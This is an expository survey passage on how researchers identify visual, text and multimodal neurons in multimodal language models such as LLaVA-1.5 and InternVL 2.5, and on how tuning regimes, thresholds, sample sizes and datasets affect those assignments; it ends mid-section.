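# Modality-Specific Neurons in Multimodal Language Models and How Instruction Tuning Affects Their Assignment

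## Neurons, image tokens and the ways a multimodal model is tuned

A multimodal language model is a language model that also takes images, audio or video as input. Many such models have three parts. An encoder turns an image into a grid of numerical vectors, a pretrained language model (the backbone) produces the answer, and a smaller trained module between them (the connector) converts the encoder's vectors into a form the backbone can process. The backbone contains several hundred thousand small computing units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every piece of the input. Some neurons produce large numbers mainly on pieces of an image, some mainly on pieces of text, and some on both. Researchers study these differences to find out whether a model processes images with dedicated neurons or with neurons it already used for language, and whether training on images changes this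 division.

### From a picture to an answer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA-1.5, a model trained only on public data. Researchers still use it for that reason. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), for example, includes the 7-billion-parameter version among its fully reproducible models. One test picture for LLaVA-1.5 shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a yellow car in city traffic. The user asks for the colour of the man's shirt in a single word or phrase, and the model outputs "Yellow".

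The picture first goes to the encoder, which comes from CLIP, a general-purpose vision system that OpenAI announced in 2021. The encoder divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The connector then maps each vector to one as long as the backbone's word embeddings, the vectors that stand for pieces of words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the original LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5, from later the same year, uses a two-layer network instead. The connector outputs 576 visual tokens, which are vectors that fill input positions in the backbone but correspond to no word in the vocabulary.

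The model splits the question into text tokens, combines them with the visual tokens in one sequence, and passes the sequence through the backbone. In LLaVA-1.5, the backbone is Vicuna v1.5, a version of the language model LLaMA-2 that had already been tuned on about 150,000 text conversations. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately with the same weights. The model uses the result at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. It then adds one token to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

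Two features of this design matter when recording neurons. First, attention carries information from the image into later text positions, so by the middle layers a text token's vector may also contain a good deal about the image. Second, training scores only the answer. Liu and colleagues maximise the product, over the answer's tokens, of each token's probability given the image, the instruction and the answer so far. No term scores the visual tokens, so training affects how the backbone processes them only through their influence on the answer.

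### The neuron and the value recorded

The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward part of each layer. LLaMA, Qwen and other large model families use a gated design there called SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed it with this formula:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here x is the vector at one input position, W, V and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The activation function is Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to z for large positive z, approaches zero for large negative z, and dips slightly below zero in between.

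A neuron is one hidden unit of this network. Neuron j consists of column j of W, column j of V and row j of W₂, and at every position it works in three steps:

1. It multiplies x by its column of W and applies Swish. The result is the gate value.
2. It multiplies x by its column of V and multiplies the gate value by the result.
3. It scales its row of W₂ by that product and adds the scaled row to the layer's output.

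In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sort neurons into visual, text, multi-modal and unknown types. They record the output of the activation function, which in a gated layer is the value after step 1. This value can misrepresent how much a neuron contributes to the layer's output. Suppose a neuron has a gate value of 4 on a visual token, where its column of V gives 0.01, and a gate value of 1 on a text token, where the column gives 3. The recorded activations are 4 and 1, so the neuron looks visual. But its products are 0.04 and 3, so nearly all of what it adds to the layer's output falls on the text token. Other researchers measure at a later step. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025), a paper on model compression, collects its features after the multiplication. Both conventions are valid, but values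 recorded under one can't be substituted for values recorded under the other.

The matrix names also differ between papers, which can mislead anyone reimplementing such an analysis. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the matrix inside the activation function the gate projection, the other input matrix the up projection, and W₂ the down projection. The formula in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers* swaps the labels "up" and "gate". Checking which matrix the code applies Swish to is safer than relying on the labels.

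The 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total. InternVL 2.5 8B, the other model that Xu and colleagues examined, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. These totals cover only the backbone's feed-forward layers, not the attention parts, the vision encoder or the connector, although the connector of LLaVA-1.5 also has hidden units. Every neuron produces a value at every token position, so a picture of 576 visual tokens with 100 text tokens yields about 238 million activations in LLaVA-1.5 7B.

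### Training stages and tuning regimes

Developers of models like LLaVA start with an existing encoder and backbone and train in two stages. In the first, alignment, they usually train only the connector, using images with captions. For the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues used 595,000 image-caption pairs, turning each into a request for a brief description with the caption as the answer. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train on questions and requests about images, paired with answers.

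After the alignment stage alone, with no visual instruction tuning, LLaVA answered the question about the shirt correctly and in a full sentence. One example is little evidence of general accuracy, but it shows that neurons whose weights came entirely from text training can process visual tokens usefully. A neuron can therefore respond mainly to images without having acquired its weights from them.

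What developers train in the instruction-tuning stage varies, and this choice is the tuning regime.

In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) updated only the connector during instruction tuning and kept the image encoder and the language-model backbone (Vicuna or FlanT5, depending on the version) frozen. The connector is a Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors that extract information from the encoder's output. It also receives the text of the instruction, so what it extracts can depend on the question. The backbone's neurons keep their weights, but their activations can still change because the retrained connector produces different visual tokens, which also alter the values on later text tokens through attention. The activations stay the same only on input without an image.

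"Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning", which introduced LLaVA-1.5, attributes part of InstructBLIP's weakness to this regime. When asked whether the ironing scene was unusual and to explain in detail, InstructBLIP answered only "yes". The paper argues that a Q-Former has too little capacity to control the length of a frozen model's answers. It also blames ambiguous prompts in the training data, and the example does not show which of the two caused the short answer.

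Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change the backbone by training only a small number of parameters. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to it. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruction-Tuned Large Multimodal Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared LLaVA models tuned with LoRA to fully tuned ones. With r = 64 they trained 0.26 billion parameters of the 13B model instead of 13 billion, and both versions scored 70.1 on LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about everyday images, drawings and memes. At 33B the scores were 71.8 with adapters and 72.0 with full tuning, and at 65B they were 72.2 and 72.3. The benchmark has only 60 questions on 24 images, and Lu and colleagues warn that differences on it may not be statistically significant. The adapters also needed their own settings. The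 33B model's score fell from 71.8 to 65.5 when it was trained with a fifth of the learning rate and a smaller scaling factor.

Which matrices carry adapters matters for a study of neurons, because adapters on the attention matrices alone would leave every neuron's weights unchanged. For Lu and colleagues' models, this can be worked out from the parameter counts. An adapter of rank r adds to an m by n matrix the product AB of two smaller matrices, which together have r(m + n) parameters. The 65B backbone has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 22,016 neurons per layer, so adapters of rank 64 would have about 0.34 billion parameters on the attention matrices alone, and about 0.80 billion if the three feed-forward matrices were included. The reported figure is 0.81 billion, including the connector, so the neurons' weights did change. However, every column of AB is a combination of the same 64 columns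 of A, so all the neurons in a layer can shift their gate weights only within one shared space of 64 dimensions, out of 8,192.

LLaVA-1.5 fine-tunes the whole backbone and keeps the vision encoder frozen. Its alignment stage trains the connector on 558,000 samples. Its instruction-tuning stage trains the connector and every weight of the backbone in one pass through 665,000 samples, about 40,000 of which are conversations without a picture. Liu and colleagues state that they always keep the encoder's weights fixed in the original LLaVA, and LLaVA-1.5 continues that recipe. *InternVL* (2023), which reuses the LLaVA-1.5 recipe for one of its chat models, also describes training the connector first and then the language model.

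Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) went furthest with InternVL 2.5, described in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*. They trained the 8B model in three stages: the connector alone on about 22 billion tokens, the encoder and connector together on about 76 billion, and the full model on about 44 billion tokens of instruction data. Several of the other sizes skip the middle stage, which is optional. Chen and colleagues found the language model far more sensitive to bad data than the encoder. Once all weights were trainable, a few thousand repetitive samples were enough to make the finished model generate text in repetitive loops.

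| Tuning regime | Model | Trained before instruction tuning | Trained in instruction tuning | Weights of the backbone's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone frozen | InstructBLIP | Q-Former | Q-Former | Unchanged |
| Low-rank adapters | LLaVA 13B, 33B and 65B of Lu and colleagues | Connector | Connector, adapters | Changed within a low-rank space |
| Backbone fully tuned, encoder frozen | LLaVA-1.5 | Connector | Connector, backbone | Free to change |
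| Everything tuned | InternVL 2.5 8B | Connector, then encoder and connector | Encoder, connector, backbone | Free to change |

Newer models do not always fit this scheme. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the connector first and then all parameters on 3 trillion tokens, mostly captions, mixed image-text documents and text recognition, with only a little instruction data. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a phase that trains the vision encoder alone, followed by phases that train the encoder and backbone together. In both cases the backbone has changed a great deal before instruction tuning proper begins, so comparing such a model before and after instruction tuning would miss most of what image training did to its neurons.

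### Two meanings of "multimodal neuron"

Interest in such neurons goes back to March 2021, when *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reported units in CLIP that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. The best-known one responds to a photograph of a spider, a picture of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man in costume or as a drawing. OpenAI compared it to the "Halle Berry" neuron that neuroscientists had found in the human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name. The units also influenced CLIP's classifications. A "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. All of these neurons are in the part of CLIP that processes images, so they receive even written words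 as pixels rather than as text.

A separate line of work looked for specialised neurons in text-only models. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched LLaMA-2 and BLOOM for neurons tied to particular languages. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), they measured how often each neuron's value rises above zero on text in each language, then used an entropy score to pick out the selective ones. Switching such neurons on or off can change the language of the output. This result led *MMNeuron* (2024) to look for neurons in multimodal models that specialise by visual domain. A few months later, *MINER* (2024) looked for neurons that specialise by input modality and claimed to be the first study of modality-specific neurons in multimodal language models.

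The term "multimodal neuron" has two meanings. In the stronger sense, which comes from CLIP, the neuron responds to the same concept in both modalities, for instance to image patches that show a doughnut and to the word "doughnuts". *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann et al., 2023) uses the term in a similar sense for units in a frozen text model that activate on image features and promote related words in the output. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pan et al., 2023) builds on that work. In the weaker sense, the neuron fires on both visual and text tokens, which need not express the same concept.

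Xu and colleagues define multi-modal neurons in the weaker sense. Their rule counts strongly activated tokens of each kind without comparing what the tokens are about, so a neuron that fired on patches of blue sky and on full stops would qualify. They report that the concepts usually match, with neckties, doughnuts and aeroplanes among their examples, but they base this on inspecting individual neurons and do not count how often it holds. One of their multi-modal neurons responds to both doughnuts and carrots, so there may be more than one concept even where image and text agree. Establishing that a neuron carries a concept across modalities requires separately comparing the image regions that activate it with the words that do.

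## How certain a neuron's type is

Xu and colleagues give each neuron four probabilities, one for each type: visual, text, multi-modal and unknown. They take the 50 image-text pairs, out of about 23,000, that activate the neuron most strongly, and sort them into four groups by whether enough visual tokens, enough text tokens, both or neither pass set thresholds. The probability of each type is the share of the 50 pairs in its group. For example, a visual probability of 0.8 means that on 40 of the 50 pairs the neuron fired strongly on visual tokens but not on text tokens.

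Xu and colleagues' type probabilities describe how consistent a neuron's strongest responses are. A visual probability of 80% does not mean that the neuron has an 80% chance of being a visual neuron. That would be true only if the probabilities were calibrated, as a weather forecast is when it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Calibrating them would require a set of neurons whose true types were known by other means, which Xu and colleagues do not have. A neuron can be perfectly consistent and still have the wrong label, for example because the thresholds are too high or because the recorded activation does not accurately reflect what the neuron adds to the layer's output.

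### Largest share or a bar of 0.8

Xu and colleagues turn the shares into labels in two ways. In the looser one, they label a neuron by its largest share, as visual-prone, text-prone and so on. Every neuron gets a label this way unless there is a tie for the largest share. Without a tie, the largest share can be as small as 0.28, with 14 of the 50 pairs of one type and 12 of each of the others. In the stricter one, a neuron has a clear assignment only if one share exceeds 0.8, which takes at least 41 pairs.

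In LLaVA-1.5 7B, 5.4% of the neurons have a share above 0.8 for visual, 14.2% for text, 5.5% for multi-modal and 5.7% for unknown. No neuron can have two shares above 0.8, so these groups do not overlap and together contain 30.8% of the neurons. The other 69%, or about 244,000 neurons, have no clear assignment. The largest-share rule still gives each of them a type, and they are most of the neurons behind any statement about the whole model.

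The paper's results use different rules for counting neurons. The overall distribution counts every neuron under the type with its largest share. By this count, text-prone neurons are the most common and the other three types are about equally frequent. To compare layers, Xu and colleagues use only the top 3% of neurons for each type, and they find visual neurons most often in the early and middle layers. Each of the four clear groups in LLaVA-1.5 is larger than 3%, so all the neurons in that comparison have clear assignments. The result therefore applies to the clearest cases, and the many visual-prone neurons with a share of 0.4 or 0.5 may be spread differently across the layers.

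The 0.8 cut-off is also arbitrary. Xu and colleagues report that 3.2% of all neurons have an unknown share of at least 0.9, 6.4% at least 0.8, 10.2% at least 0.7 and 14.6% at least 0.6. The percentage rises steadily as the cut-off falls, with no gap that would mark off a natural group. Using "above 0.8" instead of "at least 0.8" lowers the figure from 6.4% to 5.7%, a difference of about 2,500 neurons, which would be those with exactly 40 unknown pairs out of 50.

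### Margin and entropy

A neuron's label does not show how close the decision was, but its margin and entropy do. The margin is the largest share minus the second largest. The entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly the pairs are spread over the four types. It is 0 bits when all 50 pairs have the same type and 2 bits when each type has a quarter of them. Entropy is used here only to describe how mixed a neuron's profile is, although some methods use it to select neurons.

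Xu and colleagues illustrate an unclear case with a neuron whose shares are 0.4 visual, 0.1 text, 0.3 multi-modal and 0.2 unknown. The top two shares differ by 0.1, or five pairs out of 50, and the entropy is about 1.85 bits, close to the maximum. They call this neuron text-prone, but by their rule it is visual-prone, and text is its smallest share. This is probably a writing error, but a reimplementation of the rule will give the example a different label from the printed one.

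| Visual, text, multi-modal, unknown | Label by largest share | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | Visual-prone, and clear | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | Visual-prone | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | Visual-prone | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | Tie | 0 | 1.00 |

The last row shows why both the margin and the entropy are useful. This neuron fires on images in half of its strongest pairs and on text in the other half, so it has no margin, but its entropy is low because its responses fall into only two groups. Its multi-modal share is zero because it never responds to both modalities in the same pair, so a researcher who reads only that share would miss that the neuron responds to both.

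Adding shares can also give a better description of a neuron than its label does. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the neuron labeled "visual-prone" fires on visual tokens in 70% of its strongest pairs (0.4 + 0.3) and on text tokens in 40% (0.1 + 0.3).

### What 50 samples can establish

If we treat the 50 pairs as a random sample from a larger population, the usual way to express the error of a share is a 95% confidence interval. Wilson's formula works well for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. For 40 pairs out of 50, it gives a range from about 0.67 to 0.89, so a neuron at the 0.8 threshold could have an underlying share anywhere in that range. A neuron needs at least 46 of the 50 pairs for the whole interval to lie above 0.8.

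Small error rates matter because a model has many neurons. A neuron whose underlying share is 0.7 has about a 4% chance of reaching 41 pairs out of 50. If a model has 10,000 such neurons, about 400 of them will be classed as clear by chance. The unclear example's type is even less certain. Its margin of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the data are only weak evidence that it is visual rather than multi-modal.

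One remedy is to account for uncertainty when selecting neurons. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for neurons that serve a task such as writing code. It estimates how strongly each neuron contributes on average to its layer's output, then ranks the neurons by the lower end of a credible interval for that average instead of by the average itself. A neuron with few or erratic observations therefore ranks lower. For modality types, the equivalent would be to compare the lower end of the Wilson interval with the threshold.

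The interval is only a rough guide, because the 50 pairs are the most extreme 0.2% of the collection rather than a random sample. At best, it describes the make-up of that extreme tail in a larger collection of similar pictures and captions, not the other 99.8%. The pairs may also resemble each other. If 15 of the 50 show nearly the same airport scene, they carry much less information than 15 independent pairs, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

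Whether the highest activations are a good place to look is disputed. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) supports looking there. It studies concept activations, which measure how strongly a token's internal vector points in a direction associated with a concept such as joy. It finds that the highest values reliably signal the concept, but ordinary values are nearly useless for telling tokens that express it from tokens that do not. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that express a concept score higher than the 98th percentile of tokens that do not.

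*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in Llama and GPT-2, a single neuron's activations for different concepts form bell-shaped distributions that can occupy different parts of its range. If the same holds for modalities, a neuron could respond strongly to images and moderately to text, and its 50 strongest pairs would show only the images. This result concerns single neurons, so it does not contradict the result about directions. A researcher can check for missed modalities by classifying a second set of 50 pairs from lower in the neuron's range, say around the 95th percentile, and comparing the shares.

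### Finding the cause of an unclear assignment

A neuron may lack a clear type because 50 samples are too few, because its usual response is close to the thresholds, or because it really has a mixed role. Each cause needs a different check, and it makes sense to check them in this order because a problem with samples or thresholds can look like a mixed role.

A neuron's type may be uncertain because its share is calculated from too few samples. Using more samples would test this, but extending the list from the top 50 to the top 500 pairs changes what the share measures. In a collection of 23,000 pairs, the list would cover the strongest 2% instead of the strongest 0.2%, and any shift could come from the weaker responses. Enlarging the collection tenfold and keeping the fraction constant is a cleaner test. A share of 0.8 from 500 pairs has an interval of about 0.76 to 0.83, which is narrow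 enough to separate most neurons near the threshold from those well below it.

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly a selection of neurons stabilizes as more data are used. On Qwen3-4B, they ranked neurons using between 10 and 378 programming problems and compared the top 1% in each layer with the top 1% from the full set. They measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For feed-forward neurons, the overlap rose from 0.58 with 10 problems to 0.71 with 50, 0.82 with 100 and 0.89 with 200. An overlap of 0.71 between sets of equal size means they share about 83% of their neurons.

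These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because each smaller set of problems was contained in the larger ones, so the overlap had to reach 1 at the end. Two separate sets of 200 problems might produce less overlap. We also can't apply the result for 50 problems to the 50 pairs used by Xu and colleagues, who chose theirs from 23,000. But the result does show that a selection can still be changing at sample sizes where a researcher might stop.

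A neuron's type is less certain when its usual response is close to a threshold. Xu and colleagues count a pair as text-activated only if more than two text tokens exceed the activation threshold. Suppose a neuron responds to neckties in both pictures and words. A pair would count as visual if the caption mentions the tie twice, but as multi-modal if it mentions the tie three times, so the neuron's shares would depend on how often captions repeat the word. The activation thresholds, which are 2 for visual tokens and 3 for text tokens, can have a similar effect. A neuron that usually reaches 1.9 on image patches will look very different from one that usually reaches 2.1.

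A threshold sweep reveals such cases. The researcher stores the activations once, then reclassifies the pairs with each threshold set somewhat lower and somewhat higher, and varies the required numbers of tokens in the same way. This gives the fraction of settings under which each neuron keeps its label, without running the model again.

The number of neurons assigned to a type can depend heavily on the selection threshold. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) counts language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1 at thresholds from 1% to 5%. Over that range, the count rises from 269 to 1,786 for French and from 617 to 5,043 for Maltese. Chinese has slightly more neurons than Maltese at 1% (681 against 617), but fewer than half as many at 5% (2,286 against 5,043). The clear visual, multi-modal and unknown groups in LLaVA-1.5 differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so a modest change of threshold could easily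 reorder them.

The ranking of neurons tends to be more stable than the number accepted. When Wang and colleagues used only 10 samples and required more confidence to accept a neuron, the accepted share fell from 82% to 62%, but the top-ranked neurons kept their places. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a firing threshold altogether. It compares the distribution of a neuron's activations between groups of languages and selects the neuron only if the distributions overlap little enough. This still requires a cut-off for the overlap, which the method sets as a percentile over all neurons because typical overlaps differ between models.

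If more samples and different thresholds don't change the shares, the neuron may really have a mixed role. This can be tested by splitting the collection's pairs at random into two halves and comparing the neuron's shares in each. A neuron with a mixed role should have about the same shares in both halves, for example 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. If it is mostly visual in one half and mostly multi-modal in the other, the mixture in the full data was at least partly noise.

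The halves also contain fewer extreme pairs. Keeping the fraction at 0.2% leaves 25 pairs per half, and 20 out of 25 has an interval of about 0.61 to 0.91, so some disagreement is inevitable. A neuron whose underlying share is exactly 0.8 would pass the bar in one half and fail it in the other in about 49% of splits. Comparing the shares is therefore more informative than counting matching labels. If the researcher has skipped the sweep, agreement between the halves does not prove a mixed role, because a neuron close to a threshold will produce the same artificial mixture in both halves.

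A neuron can respond to a mixture of concepts without being a mixture of types. Xu and colleagues show a visual neuron that responds to people in some pictures and to a bracket in others, and its visual share could still be 1. The split into halves tests only the neuron's type, not its concepts.

### Stability across datasets and seeds

Random halves of one dataset share whatever is unusual about it. Xu and colleagues used only photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, paired with detailed descriptions. The same neurons might respond differently to charts, scanned documents or text without a picture.

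Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron in BERT, a text-only language model, can seem to respond to different patterns in different datasets. They collected the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a neuron and asked annotators to look for a pattern. One neuron's top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. From Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date, and from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets, so each result looked convincing on its own. Across four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

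The annotators looked at only 25 neurons, all from the final layer, and judged meaning rather than modality. A neuron's apparent meaning could change between datasets while it remained a text neuron, so types may well be more stable than meanings. But the cause of instability that Bolukbasi and colleagues identified applies to both types and meanings. Each dataset occupies its own region of the model's internal space, and the most extreme samples in one region need not resemble those in another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) concludes that researchers should choose the dataset with care or confirm an explanation on several.

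In the more recent *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched the 348,160 feed-forward neurons of Gemma 3 4B for those that predict whether an answer is false. They used a regression that gives nearly all neurons a weight of zero. It gave 4 to 10 neurons a nonzero weight, depending on the question set. They then repeated the search on five bootstrap samples, each drawn from the training data with replacement. The Jaccard overlap between the resulting sets of neurons averaged 0.47 for general trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions, all below the minimum of 0.7 that they propose. Neurons found using different question sets overlapped even less, with values from 0 to 0.29.

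The selections predicted well even though they were unstable. On biomedical questions, the eight chosen neurons ranked a false answer above a correct one about 97% of the time. Cavus and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Of the 22 neurons selected over the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection, and the regression picks more or less arbitrarily among such neurons. Xu and colleagues' method judges each neuron separately and can classify two similar neurons as visual, so redundancy should not make its results unstable. The dependence on the dataset could still affect it.

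Bootstrap samples can also give a number for how reliable a neuron's label is, which the type probabilities only appear to give. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) assign concepts to neurons in image classifiers. They repeat the assignment on 100 bootstrap samples and report how often each concept came up for a neuron. They then give the neuron a set of concepts instead of a single one, adding the most frequent concepts until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs.

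For modality types, one would resample the 23,000 pairs 100 times, each time taking the top 50 again and noting the winning type. The neuron with shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 would come out as visual-prone in roughly three runs out of four. Its set of types would contain both visual and multi-modal, which describes it more fairly than either label alone. Yan and colleagues' guarantee of how often such a set contains the right concept holds only if the samples are independent draws from the population of interest and the right concept leads its rivals by a fixed amount. Resampling COCO captions cannot show what would happen with charts, so a second dataset is still needed.

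Neuron types are also hard to compare across training seeds, the random starting points of a model's training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens of text across GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. Only 1–5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs. Most neurons in a backbone pretrained from scratch therefore have no match in a second backbone, so researchers can compare the overall share of each type across pretraining seeds but not individual labels.

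There is better evidence of stability within a single training run. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked the neurons that recur across five models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps and found that most of them persisted, especially in the deeper layers. These neurons are a small and probably unusually stable minority, so the result doesn't show how long an ordinary neuron keeps its role.

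## Other ways to select neurons for one modality

Xu and colleagues classify each neuron by its 50 strongest responses. Other researchers use all of a neuron's activations, or estimate how much the neuron contributes to the model's answer. These methods can give the same neuron different labels, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a claim about "visual neurons".

### How often a neuron fires

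Several methods start from the firing probability, the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation is above zero. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, set out four scores based on it. They were looking for neurons that respond to particular cultures, but the formulas work for any set of categories. For one neuron and a category c,

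P(c) = K(c) / T(c)

where T(c) is the number of tokens in the category and K(c) is the number of those on which the neuron fires.

The categories for modalities are visual tokens and text tokens, and a question with a picture contains both. Zhao and colleagues assign each whole question to a culture, so its visual and text tokens all count towards the same category. Adapting their code to modalities therefore requires labelling tokens instead of questions. Zhao and colleagues also add up tokens over all questions, so a picture with 2,000 visual tokens counts four times as much as one with 500.

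They record the value after Swish, which has the same sign as its input, so a neuron counts as firing whenever that input is positive, however slightly. Recording the value after the second multiplication in the gated layer gives different firing probabilities, because that product is positive whenever its two factors have the same sign.

Two hypothetical neurons show how the four scores differ. Neuron A fires on 40% of visual tokens and 10% of text tokens, and neuron B fires on 4% and 0.1%. In the table, p(c) is a neuron's firing probability for category c divided by the sum of its firing probabilities over all categories, and P̄ is its mean firing probability over the categories.

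| Score | Formula | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing probability on visual tokens | P(visual) | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Entropy, in nats (low means selective) | −Σ p(c) ln p(c) | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Difference from the mean | Absolute value of P(visual) − P̄ | 0.15 | 0.0195 |
| Margin | Highest P(c) − second highest P(c) | 0.30 | 0.039 |

Neuron B is more selective than neuron A by entropy, but neuron A ranks first by the other three scores. With two categories, entropy depends only on the ratio of the firing probabilities, and the margin depends only on their difference. Neuron B ranks higher by entropy because it fires 40 times as often on visual tokens as on text tokens, while neuron A fires four times as often. A neuron that fired on 40% of visual tokens and 1% of text tokens would have the same entropy as neuron B but ten times its margin.

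Ranking by entropy is better for finding neurons that almost never fire on text, such as neuron B, which fires about 23 times on a picture with 576 visual tokens but only about once in ten texts of 100 tokens each. Ranking by the margin is better for finding neurons that account for much of the difference between the model's activity on pictures and on text, such as neuron A, which fires about 230 times on the same picture and about ten times on each text.

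A neuron can also have low entropy by chance if the sample is small. In 2,000 text tokens, neuron B would fire twice on average, with a 14% chance of not firing at all. Its entropy would then be zero, the best possible score.

Zhao and colleagues guard against this by selecting in three steps:

1. They drop every neuron whose highest firing probability is below the 95th percentile of all the firing probabilities in the model.
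2. From the remaining neurons, they form a pool of those with the lowest entropy, up to five times as large as the final selection.
3. For each category, they choose the neurons in the pool that fire most often on it.

With two categories, between 5% and 10% of neurons pass the first step. Neuron B would pass only if 95% of the firing probabilities in the model were below 0.04. If both neurons reached the pool, the third step would rank neuron A above neuron B. Neurons that a paper describes as selected "by entropy" may therefore be quite different from those with the lowest entropy, and a reimplementation needs the filter as well as the formula.

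### Two categories or more

With only two categories, the absolute difference from the mean can't distinguish visual neurons from text neurons. Both firing probabilities are equally far from their mean, so every neuron gets the same score for visual as for text, and the two lists of selected neurons are identical. Keeping the sign of the difference fixes this. The signed score is half the margin between the two probabilities, so it ranks neurons in the same order as the margin.

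With three or more categories, the two scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a neuron fires on 30% of image tokens, 28% of video tokens and 2% of text tokens. Its margin is only 0.02, because the image and video rates are close, so a researcher using the margin would overlook a neuron that clearly prefers visual input. Treating image and video as one category avoids this problem. The neuron's mean rate is 0.20, and its absolute differences from the mean are 0.10 for image, 0.08 for video and 0.18 for text. Ranking by absolute difference would therefore make it a stronger candidate for a text neuron than for an image neuron, although it hardly ever fires on text. Keeping the sign of the difference prevents this error.

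Zhao and colleagues compared the scores on CVQA, a set of questions about pictures from many countries. They chose neurons using the questions in one half of the set that the model answered correctly, then tested those neurons on the other half. For each of 25 cultural groups, they set the top 1% of neurons to zero and measured how much accuracy changed on questions about that culture and about the others.

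In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the neurons with the largest margins lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on the culture they were selected for and by 0.6 points on the others. When neurons were selected by their difference from the mean, the losses were 4.6 and 1.3 points. Removing neurons selected by entropy raised accuracy by about 0.6 points on both the intended culture and the others. Removing the neurons with the highest firing probability changed about 17% of the answers for both groups, so these neurons are probably used for many kinds of question.

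The results were similar for Pangea-7B but not for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. In the LLaVA model, selecting neurons by entropy caused the largest loss, 4.4 points, and the loss was equally large on other cultures. Selecting by margin or by difference from the mean had a small effect, about 1.4 points on the intended culture.

These results are a weak guide to choosing a score for modalities. The margin has no advantage over the difference from the mean when comparing only visual and text tokens, because both scores then rank neurons identically. Entropy might also do better on modalities than on cultures, because firing may well differ more between image patches and words than between questions about two countries, which contain much the same kinds of token.

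All four scores rank neurons, and the researcher decides how many to keep. Keeping the top 1% will yield "visual neurons" even in a model that has none. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the visual and text labels among the tokens and recalculate the scores. If the top 1% score about as highly with shuffled labels, the original selection is no better than chance.

*MMNeuron* applies the entropy method to firing probabilities, but its categories are visual domains such as medicine and remote sensing, not modalities. A neuron that fires on medical samples but not on satellite pictures is specific to a domain. It may fire equally often on the visual tokens of a scan and on the words of the question about it, so its low entropy over domains does not show that it is a visual neuron.

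### Average precision in a speech and text model

*Revisiting Modality Invariance in a Multilingual Speech-Text Model via Neuron-Level Analysis* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) selects neurons with a ranking that needs no firing threshold. The paper studies SeamlessM4T v2, a model that transcribes speech and translates both speech and text. The model has separate encoders for speech and text and a shared decoder that generates the output.

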